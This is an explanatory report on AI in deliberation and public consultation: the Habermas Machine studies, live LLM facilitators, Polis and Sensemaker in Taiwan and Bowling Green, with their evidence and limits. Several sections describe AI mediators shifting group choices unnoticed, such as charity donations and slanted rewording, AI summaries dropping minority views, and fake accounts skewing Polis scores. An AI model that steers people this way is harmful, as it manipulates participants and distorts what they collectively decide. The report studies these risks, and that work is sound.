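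The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after a correction for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference between the two sets in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's. The human mediators were amateurs, and this experiment left out the round of criticism and revision, where a professional would spend much of the time. It therefore gives little evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional.

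Criticism improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, members chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred a text they had worked on, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 245 new people and included revisions by a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. Members ranked the revisions that used their criticisms above those that did not.

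The researchers also measured whether the groups became less divided, using the gap between the share of members who agree with a position and the share who disagree. A 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one member of a 3–2 group joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups grew from 23% to 39%.

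Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not become less divided. The effect therefore probably did not come only from reading other people's views. It may not require an AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The researchers measured opinions straight after the session, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on political attitudes had disappeared after five to ten months.

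### Minority views

A mediator that aims for approval could favour the majority. To check, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used these to measure where it fell between "agree" and "disagree". In groups that started out divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Apparently the first statements lean towards the majority, and the revisions move towards the minority after its members object.

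Members' own opinions, however, moved toward the majority on balance. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. So the minority gained influence over the text while losing some of its members. The measure also shows only where a statement falls between two positions, so a statement can fall at the right point and still leave out the minority's reasons.

### A representative group

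Most participants had signed up on a website for paid online tasks. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, found a group of 200 people that matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. The groups became less divided, much as in the earlier experiments, and on five questions opinion moved in the same direction across the groups.

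| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the others. Opinion on Brexit did not move. No comparison group considered the same questions without the machine, so some of these shifts may have come from just thinking about a question for 15 minutes. The participants also heard no expert testimony, which real citizens' assemblies include. The machine does not check facts, so the group statement may repeat errors in the opinions it receives.

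### Newer mediators

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Habermas Machine, with either the original models or current ones. Most of the more recent experiments instead test a language model that joins a live discussion.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), also from Google DeepMind, asked groups of three to divide money between charities. Members discussed the split in a text chat for five minutes, then each privately proposed a division. The more closely a group agreed, the more its choice counted towards the real donation of $7,200. In the larger of two studies, 675 people discussed three sets of charities, one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

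The AI did not significantly increase agreement. Groups had little room to improve, since the median group in the first round scored 91 out of 100 after its discussion. The participants were strangers dividing somebody else's money and may not have had much to disagree about, so the experiment is a weak test of what a mediator can do in a real dispute.

Most participants nevertheless preferred having an AI, often because they felt it included everyone. In the chat logs, however, messages were as unevenly divided between the three people as without an AI, and the groups wrote slightly fewer of them, 14 per discussion instead of 15. The summarising AI wrote 186 words per discussion, compared with 128 from the three people combined. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a mediator gives quieter people more of a say.

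Two other experiments gave groups a task with a correct answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator got groups to share more information without lengthening their discussions, but the groups were no more likely to pick the best option. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (November 2026), groups with either of two kinds of AI facilitation chose the correct candidate in 26 of 46 cases, compared with 15 of 46 without it. Because there were few groups, the improvement could be anywhere from slight to very large. It's unclear whether newer models or a different task explain the different results. Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so neither experiment shows that an AI helps people with opposing values.

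### Agreement between people who never meet

A group can approve a text without its members coming to trust each other more. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM's blog, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when people only write to a machine. They add that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if the participants don't trust each other.

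They reply that privacy has advantages. People can say what they think without worrying about how others will react, and participants in the 2024 experiments almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. They often said they had learned about other viewpoints. A written process might also include more of the people a policy affects, many of whom could never attend in person. These are reasonable points, but the survey answers are about the process and don't show whether a participant would be more willing to cooperate with someone from the other side a month later.

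An AI can also help people talk to each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive political chat an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. In a randomised trial, the other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their mind about the policy. This is arguably better for social cohesion than an agreed text, because cohesion depends on people dealing with opponents they still disagree with.

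*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Its premise is that AI mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. Delegating that work would let many more people take part, but they would not hear the other side themselves.

Some people won't want to use an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were reacting to a description and had not tried such a system. Still, a process that puts off sceptics will have a less representative group, however fairly it treats those who take part.

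### Steering the outcome

Whoever writes the drafts influences the result, even with a fair vote. In the voting example, if the first model never writes draft B, the group can choose only between A and C, and A wins 3 to 2. The 2024 system prevented only exact duplicates and had no mechanism to make the drafts represent the range of opinions in the group.

The wording can also carry an unintended slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured the average bias that several language models added when they polished people's posts on disputed topics or drafted new ones. A mediator rewrites the opinions of a whole group at once, so a small slant would reach everyone in it.

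The Habermas Machine study tested whether slanted statements had caused the shifts in opinion in its representative group. If they had, groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side should have moved further towards agreeing. There was a slight tendency in that direction, but it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). That is mildly reassuring, though a test on one small sample can't rule out a modest effect. The machine also has checks that a live chatbot lacks, since group members choose among several statements and criticise the winner.

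The AI had a clearer effect in the charity experiment, which used real money. People in groups with the question-asking AI gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than people in groups without a facilitator, and those with the summarising AI gave it 3.8 points less. Parisi and colleagues did not set out to look for this, and with nine charities and two kinds of AI, there were 18 comparisons in which a difference could appear by luck. But luck alone would produce each of these two results less than once in a thousand times, so it is an unlikely explanation.

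The AI kept repeating divisions that members had proposed, including unusual ones. The chat logs suggest that this shifted the groups' choices by making those divisions seem more legitimate or by giving people a number to start from. So a facilitator can steer a group without having any opinion about the charities. The private vote at the end did not prevent this influence, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI shifted their choices.

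Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the machine's predictions of how they would rank the drafts and letting them correct those predictions. They also suggest that a human mediator could edit the drafts before the group sees them. Neither step would necessarily reveal that the drafts leave out a possible compromise. Running two or three different models on the same opinions and pooling their drafts might help, since one model may draft a compromise that another misses, but it would do less about a slant that all the models share.

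### Conflicts behind the common ground

Some critics reject the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not say deliberation should aim at consensus. A system trained to maximise approval may therefore work against the free exchange of reasons that he cared about. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for.

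This worry is also practical, because if the machine wins approval by being vague, it only postpones the dispute. An employer and a cleaner, for example, can both endorse "fair pay for everyone" and still disagree about every actual wage.

The 2024 paper responds that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can record where members agree and where they disagree, which at least shows them what is left to argue about. People may also accept a statement as a fair account of the discussion without agreeing with all of it.

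*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vagueness wins approval. It measured how vague a text is by asking a varied set of people whether the text would permit particular actions. The disagreement about each action is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who say yes. It is 1 when they split evenly, 0.36 when nine in ten agree, and 0 when all agree. The text's score is the average over many actions. "Fair pay for everyone" would probably score high on an action like setting a minimum wage of £15, and "raise the minimum wage to £15" would score zero.

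They applied this to the Habermas Machine's statements from groups that had members on both sides. Vaguer statements did not win over more opponents. They drew less strong agreement and more mild agreement or neutrality, while the share who disagreed changed little. The researchers also found no lasting link between vagueness and cross-camp approval in four public consultations on Polis.

This suggests that empty phrases aren't why people approve of the machine's statements, but the evidence is indirect. Language models simulated the people who judged the cases, and in the one check against real people, their scores correlated only moderately (0.48 across 20 policies). Other differences between the statements, such as length, might also explain the pattern. Michiel Bakker worked on both the Habermas Machine and this analysis, so the analysis is not a fully independent test.

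Clear wording doesn't remove a conflict of interest either. The researchers also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so they tested the machine on milder disputes than the ones that divide communities most. On Brexit, probably the most entrenched of the nine questions in the representative group, the machine didn't shift participants' views on average.

### Beyond five people

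A human mediator can handle five opinions about as well as the machine, though the machine took seconds rather than minutes. The machine could be more useful in discussions among hundreds or thousands of people, where no person could read everything. Tessler and colleagues expect that simply giving the same system a thousand opinions might produce short, bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether the machine had invented some of the views.

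They propose working in stages. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten and have the machine write a statement for each group. The machine would then combine these statements ten at a time, treating each as one person's view, and combine the ten results into a final statement. This would produce 111 statements, and residents could inspect every one to see where their view was kept or dropped.

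The views of small minorities could be lost at every stage. If one resident in ten holds a view and the town assigns people to groups at random, about 35% of the groups have nobody who holds it and another 39% have only one person who does. The view could then be lost in either of the two later rounds, in which the machine receives only the groups' statements. The 2024 result on minority views comes from groups of up to five, where each dissenter could criticise the first statement before the machine revised it. In a town of 1,000, the same protection would require the machine to send the combined statements back to the residents for criticism, which takes more of their time.

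## Taiwan and Bowling Green: AI in public consultation

The Habermas Machine wrote statements for groups of about five people, but a government usually wants to know what a whole population thinks. Taiwan and Warren County, Kentucky, have both used AI for this. Taiwan texted random citizens and brought a few hundred of them together online to discuss AI-generated falsehoods, in meetings run by software. Warren County, whose main city is Bowling Green, let residents post ideas and vote on them, and a language model sorted and summarised the results.

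### Taiwan's assembly on AI and false information

By 2024 fraudsters were flooding Taiwan's social media with deepfake advertisements of well-known people recommending investments. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, wanted a response that avoided top-down censorship. In Tang's account, the ministry therefore asked citizens what to do.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes the procedure in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got 1,760 valid replies. Researchers then chose participants to match the population by gender, age and region. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met for an afternoon in 44 online groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups consisted of people who work in digital jobs. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, discussed them, and put questions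 to a panel of experts.

The meetings ran on a Stanford University platform that does much of a moderator's work. It gives people turns to speak, limits their time, encourages quiet members and produces a transcript. Tang stresses that the AI only facilitated, and that people had to convince the others at their table before an idea could go further.

Besides scam advertisements, the agenda covered how large platforms should use AI against false content and whether the platforms or the government should be in charge. Participants rated each proposal before and after the discussion.

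| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect AI-made content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-made content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms the integrity of information | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
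| Platforms should disclose their content algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Discussion mostly made people less enthusiastic about the proposals, especially disclosing algorithms, perhaps because they heard the arguments against it. The survey did not make them choose between proposals. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the survey did not settle which of the two should bear primary responsibility.

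The participants also differed from the population in ways the selection did not correct. About 88% had at least a college degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwanese employees. The invitations were random, but fewer than 1% of recipients sent a valid reply, and the ministry could choose participants only from that group.

### From the assembly to the law

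Some later rules resemble what the participants supported. By late May 2024, amendments to the Electronic Signatures Act allowed platforms to show only advertisements that the advertiser had signed electronically (Taipei Times, 2024). If platforms enforce this, fraudsters can no longer buy advertisements anonymously. That November, the ministry planned to introduce a real-name system for online advertisements within weeks, and Google, Meta and the messaging company Line said they would implement it (Taipei Times, 2024).

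The cabinet had also drafted an anti-fraud act, which the legislature passed in July 2024. The draft barred platforms from running advertisements with fraudulent content and required a notice on any that used a deepfake of a person. The notice requirement matches the participants' support for labels, but the ministry's report treats the draft as already written and says only that the assembly's results correspond to it. The citizens may have strengthened the government's position against the platforms without adding anything to the draft. The ministry also raised the citizens' concerns with large AI companies on 17 April, and the companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to a government testing centre.

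Advertisements that impersonate celebrities fell by about 97%, from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 by June 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). The ministry credits its AI scanning, which can check up to 40,000 cases a day (GovInsider, *Taiwan's digital ministry uses AI to combat online fraud and deep fakes*). But the new rules came in over the same period, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

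The drop also covers only one kind of fraud. A ministry official said that fraudsters' tactics keep changing, and some fraudsters may have switched to advertisements without celebrities or to private messages. Some accounts of the assembly claim that deepfake scams have disappeared from Taiwanese social media, but even a few hundred fake celebrity advertisements a week would add up to tens of thousands a year.

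### How Polis finds agreement

Taiwan is better known for Polis, an open-source tool for much larger consultations, which it used to discuss how to regulate Uber. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes how Polis works and analyses 119 Polis consultations with at least 100 participants each. Participants see one statement of up to 140 characters at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, so they can't get into arguments.

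Polis treats each person's votes as a row of numbers. It finds the two directions along which the rows differ most, uses them to place people on a flat map, and sorts those who are close together into two to five groups. It generally leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, defines the agreement score as the product of every group's estimated probability of agreement. Each group's estimate is (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2). The added numbers keep a few early votes from producing an extreme result. If three people in a group have voted and all agree, the estimate is 0.8 instead of 1.

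Suppose a town has one group of 900 people and one of 100, and everyone votes on two statements. The table leaves out the added numbers because they hardly matter with so many votes.

| Statement | Support in the group of 900 | Support in the group of 100 | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 79% | 0.56 |

Statement A gets 85 more votes than Statement B, but B scores almost three times as high because both groups like it. Community Notes also uses this approach, called bridging, which gives a small group something close to a veto.

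The veto works only if the software identifies the minority as a group. Suppose it instead splits the town into two groups of 500 over some other issue, each with 50 members of the minority. Statement A then has 87.5% support in both groups and scores 0.77, while B has 79% in both and scores 0.62, so A, the majority's favourite, wins.

Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting from the previous grouping, so the result depends partly on how the consultation unfolded. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 consultations. He doesn't claim that his version is more correct. Organisers and journalists often present the number of groups as a finding about the public, even though it partly reflects the software.

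Polis also influences which statements people see, using a formula that favours those that attract agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agrees with has 121 times the priority of an equally distinctive one that everyone rejects ((11/12)² versus (1/12)²). Unpopular ideas therefore get fewer votes, and a town can look more united than it is. A bug disabled this preference between March 2025 and July 2026, which may have affected the last days of the vote in Bowling Green.

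Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which a representative national sample felt better represented by a summary produced by an algorithm based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

### A million votes in Bowling Green

Warren County has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. Its elected head, Doug Gorman, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. From 14 February to 17 March 2025 the county instead used Polis to ask residents what the area should become. The results report, *We Asked. You answered*, reports that 7,890 residents submitted 3,940 ideas and cast 1,034,868 votes.

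The average participant voted 131 times, compared with about 33 in a typical Polis consultation, but saw only about 3% of the ideas. Each idea got about 260 votes. About 5% of the county's residents took part. Supporters often say one in ten, but that figure is based on the city's population, and the consultation was about the county's future.

Sensemaker, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit built on the company's Gemini model, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured agreement on them and wrote summaries. According to Apolitical, it did in minutes what would have taken a team days or weeks. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims an average saving of 28 working days.

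Residents agreed on many issues. Gorman told Bowling Green Daily News, for *What Could BG Be?*, that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which prepares the results for the county's planners, reports overwhelming support for more sidewalks, and strong support for protecting farmland and for building sewers before houses. Residents disliked the idea of branding the town an "AI capital".

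However, agreement on Polis comes easily. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People judge each idea separately, without having to pay for it or give up another. In Bowling Green, support for bike lanes and trails became more mixed when a proposal involved a large tax increase or less room for cars. A list of popular ideas is therefore a poor guide to what residents would choose within a budget. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who claim to save democracy with such tools are also promoting their own idea of what democracy is.

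### What the county did with the votes

Around 100 volunteers, many of them from local businesses and public bodies, worked in eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health. They combined the residents' ideas with their own and presented nine priorities to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on 30 April 2026. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) begins with creating a common story to promote the region, attracting new kinds of talent, and supporting start-ups. The sixth priority covers land use, housing and transport, where the votes showed some of the strongest agreement.

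The order may not be a ranking, but the plan doesn't report the votes for its recommendations, so readers can't tell which came from 7,890 residents and which from the volunteers. Its riverfront proposal builds on parks and whitewater facilities that were already under way, so the vote may have confirmed that project rather than started it.

*Community Sentiment Analysis* is a better basis for holding the county to the result. It groups the ideas under the headings of the county's comprehensive plan, which guides zoning and public investment, and marks where residents broadly agreed, broadly objected or were divided. Anyone can compare it with the next comprehensive plan, due in the 2027 planning cycle. The analysis is only meant to inform the planners' deliberation, so they may still decide otherwise.

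Other governments have ignored what they heard. Colombia's government published its final AI roadmap in February 2024, six days after the consultation closed. It said that citizens' comments had improved the document, but *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that the government had kept the draft's structure and content and pointed to no changes. Australia's government, by contrast, published a list matching public concerns to specific measures, such as a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. Publishing such a list takes little effort and lets participants see whether the government used their input.

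### Errors in the summaries

A summary of thousands of comments is harder to check than a vote count, which anyone can redo. The Bowling Green report marks its AI-written summaries with an asterisk and warns readers to verify its conclusions before basing decisions on them. The county also promised to publish all the data, which would let readers check the summaries.

Minority views are the most likely to be poorly represented in AI summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether they thought their own opinion was a minority one, then had language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The paper attributes this partly to the scarcity of minority opinions, which makes a model more likely to overlook them.

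Spot checks would miss many such errors. If Sensemaker had put 5% of the 3,940 ideas under the wrong topic, a volunteer who reread 100 random ideas would almost certainly find a misplaced one. But only 21 ideas concerned racial equity, and nearly 60% of such samples would include none of them, so the volunteer would probably not notice if the summary had left that subject out.

Standard tests have a similar gap. They check whether a model agrees with human labels on which comments are for or against a proposal, but not whether its list of themes keeps the range of arguments. *When Models Disagree* (2026) recommends methods that look for differences between interpretations, so that officials can see where a summary depends on a debatable reading. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that extracts evidence from each of 4,325 responses to the EU's consultation on its planned Digital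 Fairness Act and presents it in a dashboard, so that officials don't have to rely on a finished summary alone. This makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

Some researchers have proposed using language models to write comments on behalf of groups that don't take part. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones from companies, unions, law firms and individuals. About 60% of the claims in the AI's comments concerned procedure, compared with 16% in the real comments. Almost none of the AI's claims (0.8%) came from personal experience. An official who relied on the AI's comments would miss most of the information that only the public can provide.

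### Who takes part, and who only seems to

Bowling Green's organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how closely the participants resembled the county. A follow-up project, We the People, avoided this problem. The pollster Scott Rasmussen recruited about 2,500 Americans across all congressional districts and balanced the sample by gender, age, race, party and education, according to PBS.

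Open consultations are also vulnerable to fake accounts. By default, Polis recognises a participant by a browser cookie, so anyone who deletes the cookie can return as a new person. Suppose someone adds 100 fake participants to the example above, and they approve statement A, reject statement B and form a third group. A's score stays at 0.19, while B's falls from 0.56 to below 0.01. A swarm of AI accounts could vary its votes on other statements enough to look natural. Gelauff excluded two consultations from his data because of doubts about the votes.

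Random invitations make it harder to add fake participants, but low response rates weaken this protection. An attacker who controlled one Taiwanese phone number in a thousand would have received about 200 of the ministry's 200,000 messages. The attacker could have supplied a tenth of the replies by answering all of them. The fake participants would then have had to talk convincingly with nine other people for an afternoon, which is much harder than clicking "agree".

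Organisers have more influence than most attackers. They write the opening statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's data, and decide which of the participants' statements others can see. In consultations with a large and growing number of statements, they rejected 45% of participants' submissions, and Polis doesn't tell participants when their statements are rejected. Many of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or abusive, but outsiders can't easily check.

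### Whether consultation builds trust

Taiwan's assembly is one of the few such projects with any figures on trust. In all, 436 people completed both surveys, a number Liu (2024) also gives in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The share of them who trusted the digital ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%, but trust in experts rose by 9.8 points, and trust in people in the community, who had nothing to do with the event, rose by 8.2. The ministry's gain may therefore partly reflect participants' enjoyment of the event. The second survey followed directly after the discussion, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

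Bowling Green has no comparable measurement. Google reports that 83% of local residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, but this reflects their expectations for the plan and isn't evidence of trust in the county. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compared opinions before and after a face-to-face discussion that followed a Polis vote in Taiwan, but it mainly measured agreement and changes of opinion, not trust.

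Taiwan could have added a comparison group at little cost. About 1,300 people answered the ministry's text message but did not take part. The ministry could have surveyed them on the same day as the participants and again a year later, then compared the two groups after adjusting for age, education and region. It could also have told some of the non-participants what the assembly had recommended and which proposals became law, to test whether a discussion among a few hundred citizens can raise trust among the wider public.
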